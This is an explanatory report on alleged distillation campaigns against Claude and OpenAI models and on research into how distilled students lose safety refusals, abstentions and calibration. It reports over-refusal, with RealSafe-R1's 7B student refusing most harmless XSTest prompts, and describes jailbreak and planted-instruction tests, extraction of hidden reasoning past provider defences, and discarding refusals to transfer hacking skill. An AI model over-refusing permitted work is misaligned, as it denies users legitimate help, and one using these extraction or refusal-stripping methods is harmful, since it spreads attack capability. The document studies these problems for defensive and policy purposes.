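In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of harvesting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models without permission. It also claimed that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and are unlikely to retain the protections that American developers build against uses such as making bioweapons or attacking computer networks.

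The claim has since become part of the case for restricting Chinese access to American AI, so it matters whether it is true and, if so, whether harvesting is the reason.

### Different versions of the claim

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, the Frontier Model Forum made a narrower claim about programming, arguing that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but have learned "little, if any, of the safety training" of the models they copied. By October, Anthropic was using more cautious wording, writing in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that companies had in practice released such models without "proportionally robust safeguards". OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, also treats distillation as a safety issue.

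These versions need different evidence. The Forum's claim is about what a student learns from its teacher's text, and the earlier experiments bear on it directly. The February claim is about the finished model, which also depends on everything else its developer did. The October wording compares a model's safeguards with its abilities, so it could be true of a model that refuses as often as its predecessor but is much better at hacking.

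Some safeguards cannot pass to a student through refusals in its training data. In the over-refusal test of Claude Opus 5, a separate classifier did most of the blocking, and a student that copied every written refusal would still lack that classifier. Anyone running a model with downloadable weights, including an American one, can also leave the classifier out.

### What the campaigns collected

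Anthropic has released figures in stages. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a letter to US senators about Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (Begeek, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic described five campaigns totaling nearly 200 million exchanges and attributed about three quarters of those exchanges to Alibaba.

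| Accused developer | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | February | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |
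| Alibaba | June | nearly 29 million | – |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | – |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so adding them would probably count some exchanges twice. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the targets in the September report. The targets were again agent skills, tool use, coding, data analysis and reasoning.

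OpenAI reported a smaller campaign, this time aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on two days in July, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

The share of refusals in these harvests is unknown, but the list of targets strongly suggests that the prompts were chosen to target particular skills. Anthropic gives an approximate example of the prompts it saw, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data. Variations on it arrived tens of thousands of times. A model has no reason to refuse such a request. CNAS says more generally that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to prompt and in what volume.

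A low share of refusals can still be a large number. At 1.9%, the lowest refusal share that Kireyev counted, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would include about 247,000 refusals. Coding prompts surely draw far fewer, but even one refusal in 10,000 would leave 1,300, more than twice the 500 examples that made a base model substantially safer in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment. However, those 500 were 2.4% of the training data, while 1,300 would be 0.01% of this harvest. None of the experiments described so far shows whether the number or the share matters more at this size. Many of the 1,300 would be "cannot" answers, and a developer who filtered for working code would discard nearly all of them.

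### Grading, politics and hacking

In one reported use, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that Claude served as a reward model, which scores a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The student then learns from scores on its own answers and may never be trained on any text that Claude wrote. Whether this makes it more or less likely to refuse depends on the rubric. A rubric that rewarded only correct, complete answers would penalise refusals, much as GPT-4's scores could have done in Zephyr's preference training. If the rubric rewarded declining harmful requests, Claude's grading would make the student safer.

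Anthropic says that developers harvest reinforcement learning tasks as well as answers. When a student is trained on those tasks, the teacher provides only the questions, and the student's refusals depend on how its own developer rewards it.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to produce "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was harvesting examples of evasion. A collector who wants a model to decline certain requests can have a teacher model help write the training data, as Bianchi and colleagues did when they got safe answers from GPT-3.5-turbo.

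Hacking is the most likely exception to prompt selection. Anthropic says that Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), another Chinese developer, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Requests about finding or exploiting software flaws are often borderline, and a teacher model would probably refuse some of them. If a collector discarded those refusals and kept the answers, it would be applying refusal deletion to the prompts where it should do the most damage.

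A collector may be able to make a student model better at attacks without sending any prompt that the teacher would refuse. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, using either exact reasoning traces or high-level summaries. The students trained on exact traces did better after SFT and a little reinforcement learning. Defensive skills overlap heavily with offensive ones, so training on permitted requests could improve both.

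### How reliable the accusations are

Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It has not published the underlying data. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of its July campaign to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence.

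US security agencies have since backed the broader accusation. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies date the harvesting to late 2024 or earlier, call it the core of the companies' development strategy, and allege that DeepSeek used harvested output to train R1 and V3. If that is right, some output from American models may have indirectly influenced the models distilled from R1, although DeepSeek generated their training examples itself.

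Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, described the dispute more neutrally in testimony to the US Senate in April. She referred to the 16 million exchanges as interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts", and described the breach as contractual, because the American companies' terms forbid using their models to train direct competitors (Toner, 2026). The breach has no bearing on whether the resulting model is safe, since the same answers would have the same effect on a student model if their collector had paid for a licence.

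Chinese responses have mostly concerned the accusers' motives. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published by the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely adopted compression technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic itself describes it as legitimate when a company distils its own models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute, since it sells the models that the campaigns allegedly copied, and it has long advocated tighter export controls on chips. However, neither of Tian's points is evidence of whether the accused companies' models are safe.

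### Less reasoning to harvest

Both American companies say they have since made harvesting much harder. In October, Anthropic estimated from early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports this as a 10-fold to 100-fold fall in the reasoning tokens extracted. In November, OpenAI reported that in its own tests, one kind of attempt to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

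These defences should slow the transfer of skills, but they could also make students less safe. The R1 students seem to have lacked examples in which reasoning about a harmful request leads to a refusal. When a teacher hides its reasoning, a collector who keeps its refusals gets only the final text, and the student has to learn the reasoning behind them from another source. This effect is small if, as the reported targets suggest, hardly anyone was collecting refusals.

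O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning for a different reason. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and often need them to notice that an automated process is going wrong.

### Safety tests of the accused developers' models

Independent tests generally support the view that some of these models have weaker safeguards than leading American ones. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a common jailbreak on overtly malicious requests. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated version of R1, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. On average, agents running on R1-0528 were twelve times as likely to follow them as agents running on the American models.

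That very large gap mainly measures resistance to attack. The original R1 had responded safely to most of Jiang and colleagues' plain harmful requests, so, like Vicuna, it had learned to handle obvious ones. "Not proportionally robust" therefore describes R1 fairly well, but "lack safeguards" is too strong.

An independent evaluation in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused fewer weapons-related requests than GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Moonshot had released the model a few weeks before Anthropic's February accusation, so its training could have included some of the 3.4 million exchanges. Harvested coding and tool-use data would contain almost no refusals about weapons. The result is consistent with missing refusals having weakened the model's safety, but also with Moonshot having put less effort into safety on that subject.

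Comparing a Chinese model with an American one can't separate these explanations, because the two also differ in their base models and in their developers' safety budgets and policies on borderline requests. A useful comparison would test two versions of the same Kimi model, one trained with the harvested text and one without.

Poor safety isn't inevitable in the accused companies' models. Alibaba's QwQ was much safer than R1 on Jiang and colleagues' plain requests, which shows that Alibaba knew how to train a reasoning model to refuse. Alibaba released QwQ well before the 2026 campaigns that Anthropic described, so this result isn't evidence about the effect of harvesting Claude.

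### Whether harvesting caused the weaknesses

Harvesting can explain a model's weak safety only if the harvested text contains few useful refusals, that text makes up enough of the training data to matter, and the developer's later safety training fails to compensate for the missing refusals. There is good evidence only for the first condition.

The second is very uncertain. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train the R1 students, and some of them were grading tasks. Alibaba's 151 million would be a huge fine-tuning dataset, but nobody outside the company knows how many of those exchanges it kept or what else it trained on. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The agencies' statement that distillation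 is the "core" of the companies' strategy is a judgement. The "billions of tokens" are few compared with the trillions that developers commonly use to train a base model, but they could still be a large part of the much shorter training that shapes how a chatbot answers.

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, has also questioned how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions. This is reasonable, because blocking harvesting would do little to reduce the danger if harvested text supplied only a small part of a model's skill, and it would not restore missing refusals if the developer's own policy explained their absence.

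The third condition is the least likely to hold, because all of these companies run their own later training, as DeepSeek did to make R1's answers safer. A developer can put safety training last, so that training on harmless harvested data doesn't weaken it afterwards. Whether the harvested data contains Claude's refusals then matters much less than which answers the developer rewards.

DeepSeek's models also avoid subjects their developer wants them to avoid, such as the sensitive Chinese topics in the CTGT test. A company that can train a model to do this could presumably train it to refuse more requests about weapons or malware, which suggests that the company's priorities explain at least part of the weakness. This evidence is not conclusive, because teaching a model to deflect questions about a known list of political subjects is probably easier than teaching it to resist jailbreaks.

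In October 2026, Moonshot, which has been accused of large-scale harvesting, gave a more direct example of a developer adding its own safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The safeguard was modest, since 81% is still far above the previous model's 33%. It also works by removing knowledge, so it doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses more often.

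### Harvesting can raise the danger without changing refusals

The Kimi scores point to a better argument for worrying about distillation. A harmful request leads to real harm only if the model complies and its answer is good enough to be useful. Write *c* for the probability that it complies and *q* for the probability that a compliant answer is useful. The chance that a harmful request gets useful help is then

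$$P(\text{useful harmful help})=c\,q$$

Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful requests, and 10% of those answers are useful. It then gives useful help on 4% of harmful requests. If training on harvested data raises the useful share to 50% without changing how often the model refuses, that figure rises to 20%. Removing every refusal from the original model would raise it only to 10%, so in this example the gain in skill does more damage than losing all the refusals would.

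This supports Anthropic's October wording better than its February wording. A developer who harvests advanced skills faster than it improves its safety training will end up with disproportionately weak safeguards, even if the harvested text doesn't change the model's refusals. The remedy would also be different. Adding a few thousand refusals to the harvested dataset would be easy, but the model would need safeguards that match its new abilities, including resistance to jailbreaks.

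It also limits what critics can conclude from a modest effect on refusals. Sokhansanj asks how much distillation contributes to the threat, and any answer has to include the skills it transfers. The accused companies targeted valuable abilities, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that exact reasoning traces help to transfer them, but no public experiment measures how much worse those companies' models would be without the harvested text.

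The drop in harvesting that Anthropic reported in October may offer a rough test of whether harvested text made the models refuse less. If models trained mostly on later data improve more slowly but refuse about as often, harvesting probably contributed to their skill, and the developers' own choices probably explain the refusal rate. If the models start refusing more without any change in safety training, the harvested text was probably part of the reason earlier models refused less. But the companies still have the data they collected earlier and may change their safety training at the same time, so outsiders would need to know far more about each model's training than any of the accused developers has disclosed.

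## Missing "I don't know" answers and overconfidence in distilled models

Harvested data can also lack "I don't know" answers, because a filter for correct answers removes all of them. Choosing competition problems and programming exercises as prompts has the same effect, since these nearly always have an answer.

A student model can usually copy its teacher's decisions about which harmful requests to refuse, because a request for help with fraud is harmful whichever model receives it. Copying the teacher's decisions about when to say "I don't know" is less reliable, because models differ in what they know, such as the year of a battle, and a small student will know less than its teacher.

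### Copying a teacher that knows more

Suppose a teacher and a student face 1,000 new factual questions. The teacher knows the answers to 800 and abstains on the rest. The student knows 500 of those 800, and any guess it makes on the other questions is wrong. The table compares three ways of training the student.

| Model | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
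| Teacher | 800 | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| Student trained only on verified answers | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Student that also copies the teacher's abstentions | 800 | 500 | 300 | 63% |
| Student that abstains by its own knowledge | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100% |

Keeping the teacher's abstentions in the training data prevents 200 of the 500 errors. The other 300 remain because the teacher could answer those questions correctly but the student can't. Training on all of the teacher's responses, with none filtered out, would therefore still teach this student to answer questions it can't answer correctly. This seems to have happened with the 2023 chatbots that learned ChatGPT's authoritative tone without its extra knowledge.

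Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, a paper from Salesforce, derived a similar result for numerical confidence. They studied self-distillation, in which one model plays both parts and the teacher's copy also sees some help *z*, such as a worked solution. Let μ(*x*) be the student's chance of answering question *x* correctly alone, and μ_T(*x*, *z*) the teacher's chance with the help. If the help raises accuracy on average, then

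$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mu_T(x,z)-\mu(x)\right]>0$$

A student that learns to state the teacher's confidence will therefore overstate its chances of being right, on average. In the example above, the teacher's average chance is 0.8 and the student's is 0.5, so the student would be overconfident by 30 percentage points. In ordinary harvesting, the extra information is in the teacher's parameters instead of its prompt, but the same mismatch arises.

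The teacher may be overconfident too. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher with an average confidence of 74.5% but an accuracy of 44.7%. Access to the teacher's token probabilities wouldn't help a student much if the student copied that overconfidence.

The Salesforce team's experiments only partly support its claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse. After one form of self-distillation, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97%, but its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 points to 48. Stated confidence rose and the gap shrank in all eight of the team's comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two training methods.

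The clearer damage was that the confidence scores became less useful. On a tool-use task, the chance that Qwen3-8B gave a correct answer a strictly higher score than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, because it scored almost everything near 100%. Users could no longer tell from the scores which answers to check. But the same measure improved for Olmo-3-7B on that task.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether 20 models abstain when a question has no definite answer. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 such questions. Some concern things nobody knows yet, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others contain a false assumption, depend on personal opinion or recent news, or leave out something essential, such as the dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. For mathematics and science, the researchers took problems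 from existing benchmarks and deleted everything before the final question.

They left out requests that a model should decline for safety reasons, so the scores measure only how models handle uncertainty. Their main measure was recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false assumption counted as abstaining. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The judge's prompt included the correct label for whether to abstain, which may have inflated recall, though probably for all the models.

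Two of the models, DeepSeek's 70B model and s1.1, were distilled from R1. Another team trained s1.1 on about 1,000 of R1's reasoning traces. The test also included the instruct models that both started from, so each can be compared before and after distillation.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek's 70B student, built on it | 81% | 46% |
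| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, built on it | 80% | 43% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 80% | 66% |

Recall fell by 20 points for one student and 28 for the other. Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop of 24%, which must mean percentage points, because the relative drops were 30% and 39%. Both students also abstained less on the altered mathematics and science problems, subjects in which training had made them stronger. They often made up the missing information and then solved the problem.

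This loss more plausibly comes from a shortage of examples of abstention than from a gap in knowledge between teacher and student. DeepSeek's filter for correct answers would have removed any abstentions from its reasoning data, and 1,000 problems chosen for reasoning practice would have called for few, if any. A knowledge gap can't explain much of the loss, because R1's abstentions on questions that nobody could answer, such as working out a dose without the dog's weight, would have been right for the students too.

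Results for Tülu 3, a set of models with openly published training stages, support the same conclusion. After its developers trained a Llama base model with SFT, the model abstained much less often on questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data had few such prompts, which would make this a case of prompt selection.

They also suspect reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. In Tülu 3, however, that stage lowered average recall by only one or two points. DeepSeek's 70B student had no such stage, so any harm from those rewards must have come through R1's text. The researchers didn't test R1. If R1 rarely abstains, the students may have learned this from it. If R1 abstains often, missing examples of abstention are the more likely cause.

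The testing method may also have exaggerated the loss. The researchers cut off each reasoning trace after about 4,000 tokens and added a "Final Answer" prompt, which could discourage a student from saying there is no answer. The instruct models were not given this prompt.

Still, the students seemed to detect problems that they didn't report in their final answers. The judge found many more expressions of uncertainty when it read the traces as well as the answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain, much like the models that recognise a harmful request and comply anyway. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, made it more accurate but left its abstention on the mathematics problems the same or worse.

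Long reasoning doesn't have to reduce abstention this much, since o1 was as accurate as the students and abstained about as often as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. All these models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models abstain.

### Doubt that the training data leaves out

Even without a filter, collecting only one answer per prompt loses information. Suppose a teacher model answers a question with one date 60% of the time, a second date 25% of the time, and "I'm not sure" the remaining 15%. A single sample will probably be the first date, with no hint of the other answers. Over many similar questions, the samples would roughly match the teacher's proportions, but a student trained on the same file several times can learn one fixed answer to each question.

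In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) used GPT-2 as the teacher and a smaller version of it as the student, on biomedical questions. Students trained on one sampled answer per prompt produced a narrower range of answers than the teacher did. Training on five answers per prompt raised the average similarity of the students' answers to the correct ones from 0.319 to 0.353, and their variability tracked the teacher's more closely.

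The evidence is limited, though. In another experiment in the same paper, which held the teacher's outputs fixed, students varied slightly more than the teacher. GPT-2 is also a tiny model from 2019, very different from anything a developer would harvest today. Sampling more answers also would not bring back abstentions if the collector then kept only the correct ones.

One group studied doubt within the reasoning itself in two papers. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek's 7B student solve 100 mathematics problems, first without help and then with a full solution provided. They counted how often it used ten words that tend to signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". With the solution, the average fell from 182.5 per answer to 8.8, and the answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900.

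They then retrained the student on 800 correct answers of each type and gave it four mathematics tests:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| 800 answers written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| 800 answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

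Every answer in both sets was correct, so a correctness filter would have kept them all. The confident set did far more damage, presumably because it taught the student to write as if it already knew the solution. The sets also differed greatly in length, so the missing doubt may not fully explain the difference. But penalising the ten words directly during reinforcement learning also lowered performance, although by less, which suggests that the missing doubt contributed.

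This effect depends on the task. Earlier work found that self-distillation both reduced expressions of doubt and raised accuracy in chemistry, where the training and test questions were of the same few types.

The group's other paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), shows that expressed doubt is a poor guide to whether a model is wrong. When four reasoning models corrected themselves with no visible error to prompt them, their reasoning had gone wrong only 24% of the time on average. Yet inserting a line such as "Wait, is that correct?" into failed attempts by two base models corrected around 15% of them, so doubt can be useful even when it is poorly calibrated. The paper also reports that about 800 examples are enough to teach a model to express doubt or to suppress the habit. Most harvested datasets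 are much larger than that.

Harvesters may collect more confident text as providers hide their models' reasoning. Final answers and summaries leave out most of the false starts, much like answers written with the solution already known. Nobody in these experiments trained a model on such summaries, so their effect on how much doubt a distilled model expresses is a guess.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports overconfident errors in students whose teachers had been deliberately altered to make distillation fail. The teachers kept their own skills, but models distilled from them performed badly. One such student, built on Gemma-3-4B, fell from 69% to 28% on a test of everyday knowledge. The researchers read answers to questions that students had got right before distillation and got wrong afterward. Many were fluent and false, with no sign of uncertainty.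 The researchers hypothesize that reinforcement learning rewards teachers for guessing and that students copy the habit. They didn't measure confidence, and the teachers were designed to harm students, so the result can't show how often ordinary distillation causes such errors.

Their tests of ordinary teachers, which are more relevant to normal practice, compared a student's right and wrong attempts at the same question to see which the teacher's probabilities favoured. On SuperGPQA, a hard knowledge test, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher favoured the wrong attempt 66% of the time. Distillation from its probabilities could therefore push a student towards confident errors. The altered teachers' students also showed the opposite fault, as some reached a correct answer, kept rechecking it and switched to a wrong one.

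### Refusal, abstention and calibration in the same student

Refusing harmful requests, abstaining when it doesn't know the answer, and being well calibrated are different abilities, and a model can have one without the others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that abstention scores should exclude safety refusals, because a refusal follows a policy and doesn't show what the model knows. It also points out that an abstention rate doesn't measure whether a model abstains on the right questions.

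A simple scoring rule connects abstention with calibration. Give a right answer 1 point, subtract *k* points for a wrong one, and score an abstention as zero. A model with probability *p* of being right should answer only if

$$p-k(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With *k* = 3, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A student whose true chance of being right is 50% should abstain, but if it has copied a teacher's 90% confidence, it will answer. When wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) notes that common rewards for reasoning models work this way. It also cites a 2026 finding by Kumaran that a model's stated confidence is a far better predictor of whether it will abstain than of whether it will be right.

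None of the studies above measured all three in one student. Kirichenko and colleagues left out harmful requests and didn't score numerical confidence, while the Salesforce team measured confidence but not refusal. Wang says that distillation papers rarely report a loss of calibration or of safety boundaries unless that loss is their subject.

DeepSeek's 70B student comes closest, because different teams measured two of the three. It abstained less than the instruct model it started from, but it looked less safe in an English comparison and slightly safer in a Chinese one. In any case, one student is too few to establish a correlation.

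The refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found for different kinds of prompts partly overlap, so training that makes a student more likely to answer in general could weaken both safety refusals and abstentions, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Labelling questions by what the student knows

The worked example suggests the remedy of training each student to abstain on questions it can't answer itself. *R-Tuning* (2023) did this with three LLaMA-type models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The method first compares the model's answer to each training question with the known answer. The main version then trains the model to give the correct answer and state whether it is sure. A variant replaces the answer with "I do not know" on questions the model got wrong.

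The variant abstained on a very high share of unanswerable questions, while the original models and those with ordinary fine-tuning rarely did. The paper calls these abstentions refusals, but they have nothing to do with harm. A model that always answered "I do not know" would also do well on this test, so a model's accuracy on the questions it still answers matters just as much.

Later methods apply the same idea to distillation. *GLiDE* (2026) is a model distilled to choose among listed options, one of which is to abstain. Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce instead corrected the confidence score. Their method samples several answers from the student, usually eight, and measures the fraction that are right. It then trains the student to state that fraction as its confidence, in place of the teacher's near-certainty, while still learning the teacher's reasoning.

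| Student and task | Confidence, usual method | Accuracy, usual method | Confidence, corrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 97% | 49% | 38% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 99.6% | 68% | 70% | 71% |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 88% | 45% | 53% | 45% |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 98% | 68% | 89% | 72% |

The correction barely reduced accuracy and removed most of the overconfidence in three of the four cases. It made Qwen3-8B 12 points underconfident on science and left Olmo 17 points overconfident on tool use. It also helped on an unfamiliar subject. When the team trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and tested it on chemistry, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 36 points with the correction and 60 without.

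R-Tuning measures what the model knows before training, so some of its labels become wrong if the harvested answers then teach the model new facts. The Salesforce method avoids this by sampling from the student as it learns. Both methods need a way to check answers, which is easy for a harvester who already has verified solutions in mathematics but much harder for open-ended questions.

Questions that nobody can answer need a different remedy, because a student can safely copy its teacher's good abstentions on them. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest adding more prompts with missing information to SFT data. They didn't test this, but they found that a system prompt telling models to question false assumptions and ask for missing details made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little unnecessary abstention. A developer can add such a prompt to an existing student immediately.

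## Restoring refusals through better data and the student's own answers

Restoring safety refusals usually takes further training, which can damage the skills a student was distilled for. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. It was almost absent in the chatbots of 2023, since training on a few hundred refusals made a base model much safer without lowering its benchmark scores, but reasoning models are easier to damage.

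Jiang and colleagues measured the tax on two of the R1 students. They took about 40,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and trained each student on one of two sets of answers. GPT-3.5 wrote one set, without reasoning traces. R1's 70B student wrote the other, with traces, and that set is the SafeChain dataset. The 7B student's results were as follows:

| Further training | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, jailbreaks | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
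|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 50.4% | 83.4% | 39.3% |
| GPT-3.5's answers | 4.8% | 3.2% | 79.4% | 14.5% |
| SafeChain | 46.6% | 38.8% | 83.6% | 39.6% |

Training on GPT-3.5's answers nearly eliminated the student's unsafe responses, but it also cut the student's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, by more than half. Training on SafeChain did not lower that score, but the student still responded unsafely to almost half of the plain requests. Both datasets raised its score on HumanEval, a set of simpler programming tasks. GPT-3.5's short answers may have taught the student to skip its reasoning, which would hurt most on hard problems.

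### Reasoned refusals from a teacher

SafeChain's weak effect on safety may come from the way the team filtered it. The 70B student answered each of 50,000 prompts five times, and the team kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard rated all five answers safe. If that model answers a prompt safely with probability *q*, the prompt survives with probability $q^5$, which is 59% for *q* = 0.9 and 3% for *q* = 0.5. The filter therefore removed most of the prompts that the model often answered unsafely, which are probably the most useful for training a student. Harmless prompts, which WildJailbreak also contains, would nearly always pass. According to *Safety for Whom?*, a later dataset, UnsafeChain, instead builds corrected answers to prompts that at first drew unsafe ones.

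*STAR-1* used far fewer examples and chose them much more strictly. The team pooled 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, and the team wrote a policy for each category with rules on what to refuse. DeepSeek-R1 then answered every instruction with the relevant policy in its prompt. The team left the policy out of the finished examples, so a student has to learn to recall the rules itself. This is a form of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

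GPT-4o scored each example for safety, for citing the right rules and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The team cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly dropping examples from the most crowded sources and categories.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, gave R1 a simpler instruction to look for risks while thinking and refuse clearly if it found an obvious one. They had found that R1, when given detailed policies, sometimes justified answering a harmful request by assigning it to a less strict category. They collected 10,000 answers to direct harmful requests and 5,000 to jailbreaks, and discarded every answer that was not an explicit refusal.

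Both teams trained the same five R1 students. The STAR-1 columns give averages over four safety benchmarks and five reasoning benchmarks. The RealSafe-R1 columns give results on XSTest, which also has 200 unsafe prompts, and an average over four tests in mathematics, science and programming.

| Student | STAR-1: safe answers | STAR-1: reasoning | RealSafe-R1: unsafe prompts refused | RealSafe-R1: harmless prompts answered in full | RealSafe-R1: reasoning |
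|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2% → 43.0% | 35.5% → 85.5% | 78.4% → 18.4% | 40.8% → 38.8% |
| 7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4% → 57.4% | 35.5% → 98.0% | 90.0% → 9.6% | 59.5% → 58.5% |
| 8B | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3% → 55.2% | 24.5% → 87.0% | 90.8% → 56.8% | 55.4% → 54.6% |
| 14B | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2% → 68.8% | 24.5% → 87.0% | 94.0% → 74.8% | 68.0% → 69.1% |
| 32B | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8% → 76.1% | 26.5% → 81.0% | 94.0% → 79.2% | 71.0% → 69.9% |

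STAR-1 raised the share of safe answers by 40.0 percentage points on average and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1. All five students ended up safer on these benchmarks than instruct models of the same size and family, which scored between 80.7% and 88.0%. The reasoning losses may be partly noise, because one of the five reasoning tests has only 30 problems and a single extra mistake on it lowers the average by 0.7 points.

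STAR-1's advantage over SafeChain had little to do with the number of examples. In the STAR-1 team's tests, the 7B student gave safe answers 67.1% of the time after training on 1,000 random SafeChain examples and 70.6% after training on all 40,000. Its score was 83.9% after training on a lower-scoring batch of 1,000 STAR-1 examples and 93.3% after training on the top-scoring batch. The team credits the policies and the strict scoring. But every STAR-1 prompt is harmful, while SafeChain mixes in harmless ones, so a higher share of refusals could explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues' tests of the 8B student are consistent with this explanation, since SafeChain training barely changed how often it refused XSTest's unsafe prompts, from 24.5% to 25.0%.

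The reasoning traces mattered much more for the smaller student. When the STAR-1 team deleted them from the training data, the 1.5B student's share of safe answers fell from 90.3% to 54.1%, while the 8B student's fell only from 94.6% to 89.5%. Ordinary instruct models, which write no traces, did better when trained on the data without them. These results support the idea that the R1 students lacked examples in which reasoning about a harmful request leads to a refusal. Training models to reason before refusing also makes them more expensive to run, because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, they write more text for every answer.

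### Harmless look-alikes

RealSafe-R1 shows that training on a dataset of only refusals can make a student refuse harmless prompts. Its 7B student refused 88.8% of those in XSTest, and even the 32B student refused a question about how best to execute a risky plan. Zhang and colleagues describe the rise in over-refusal as slight, but that understates it for all five students.

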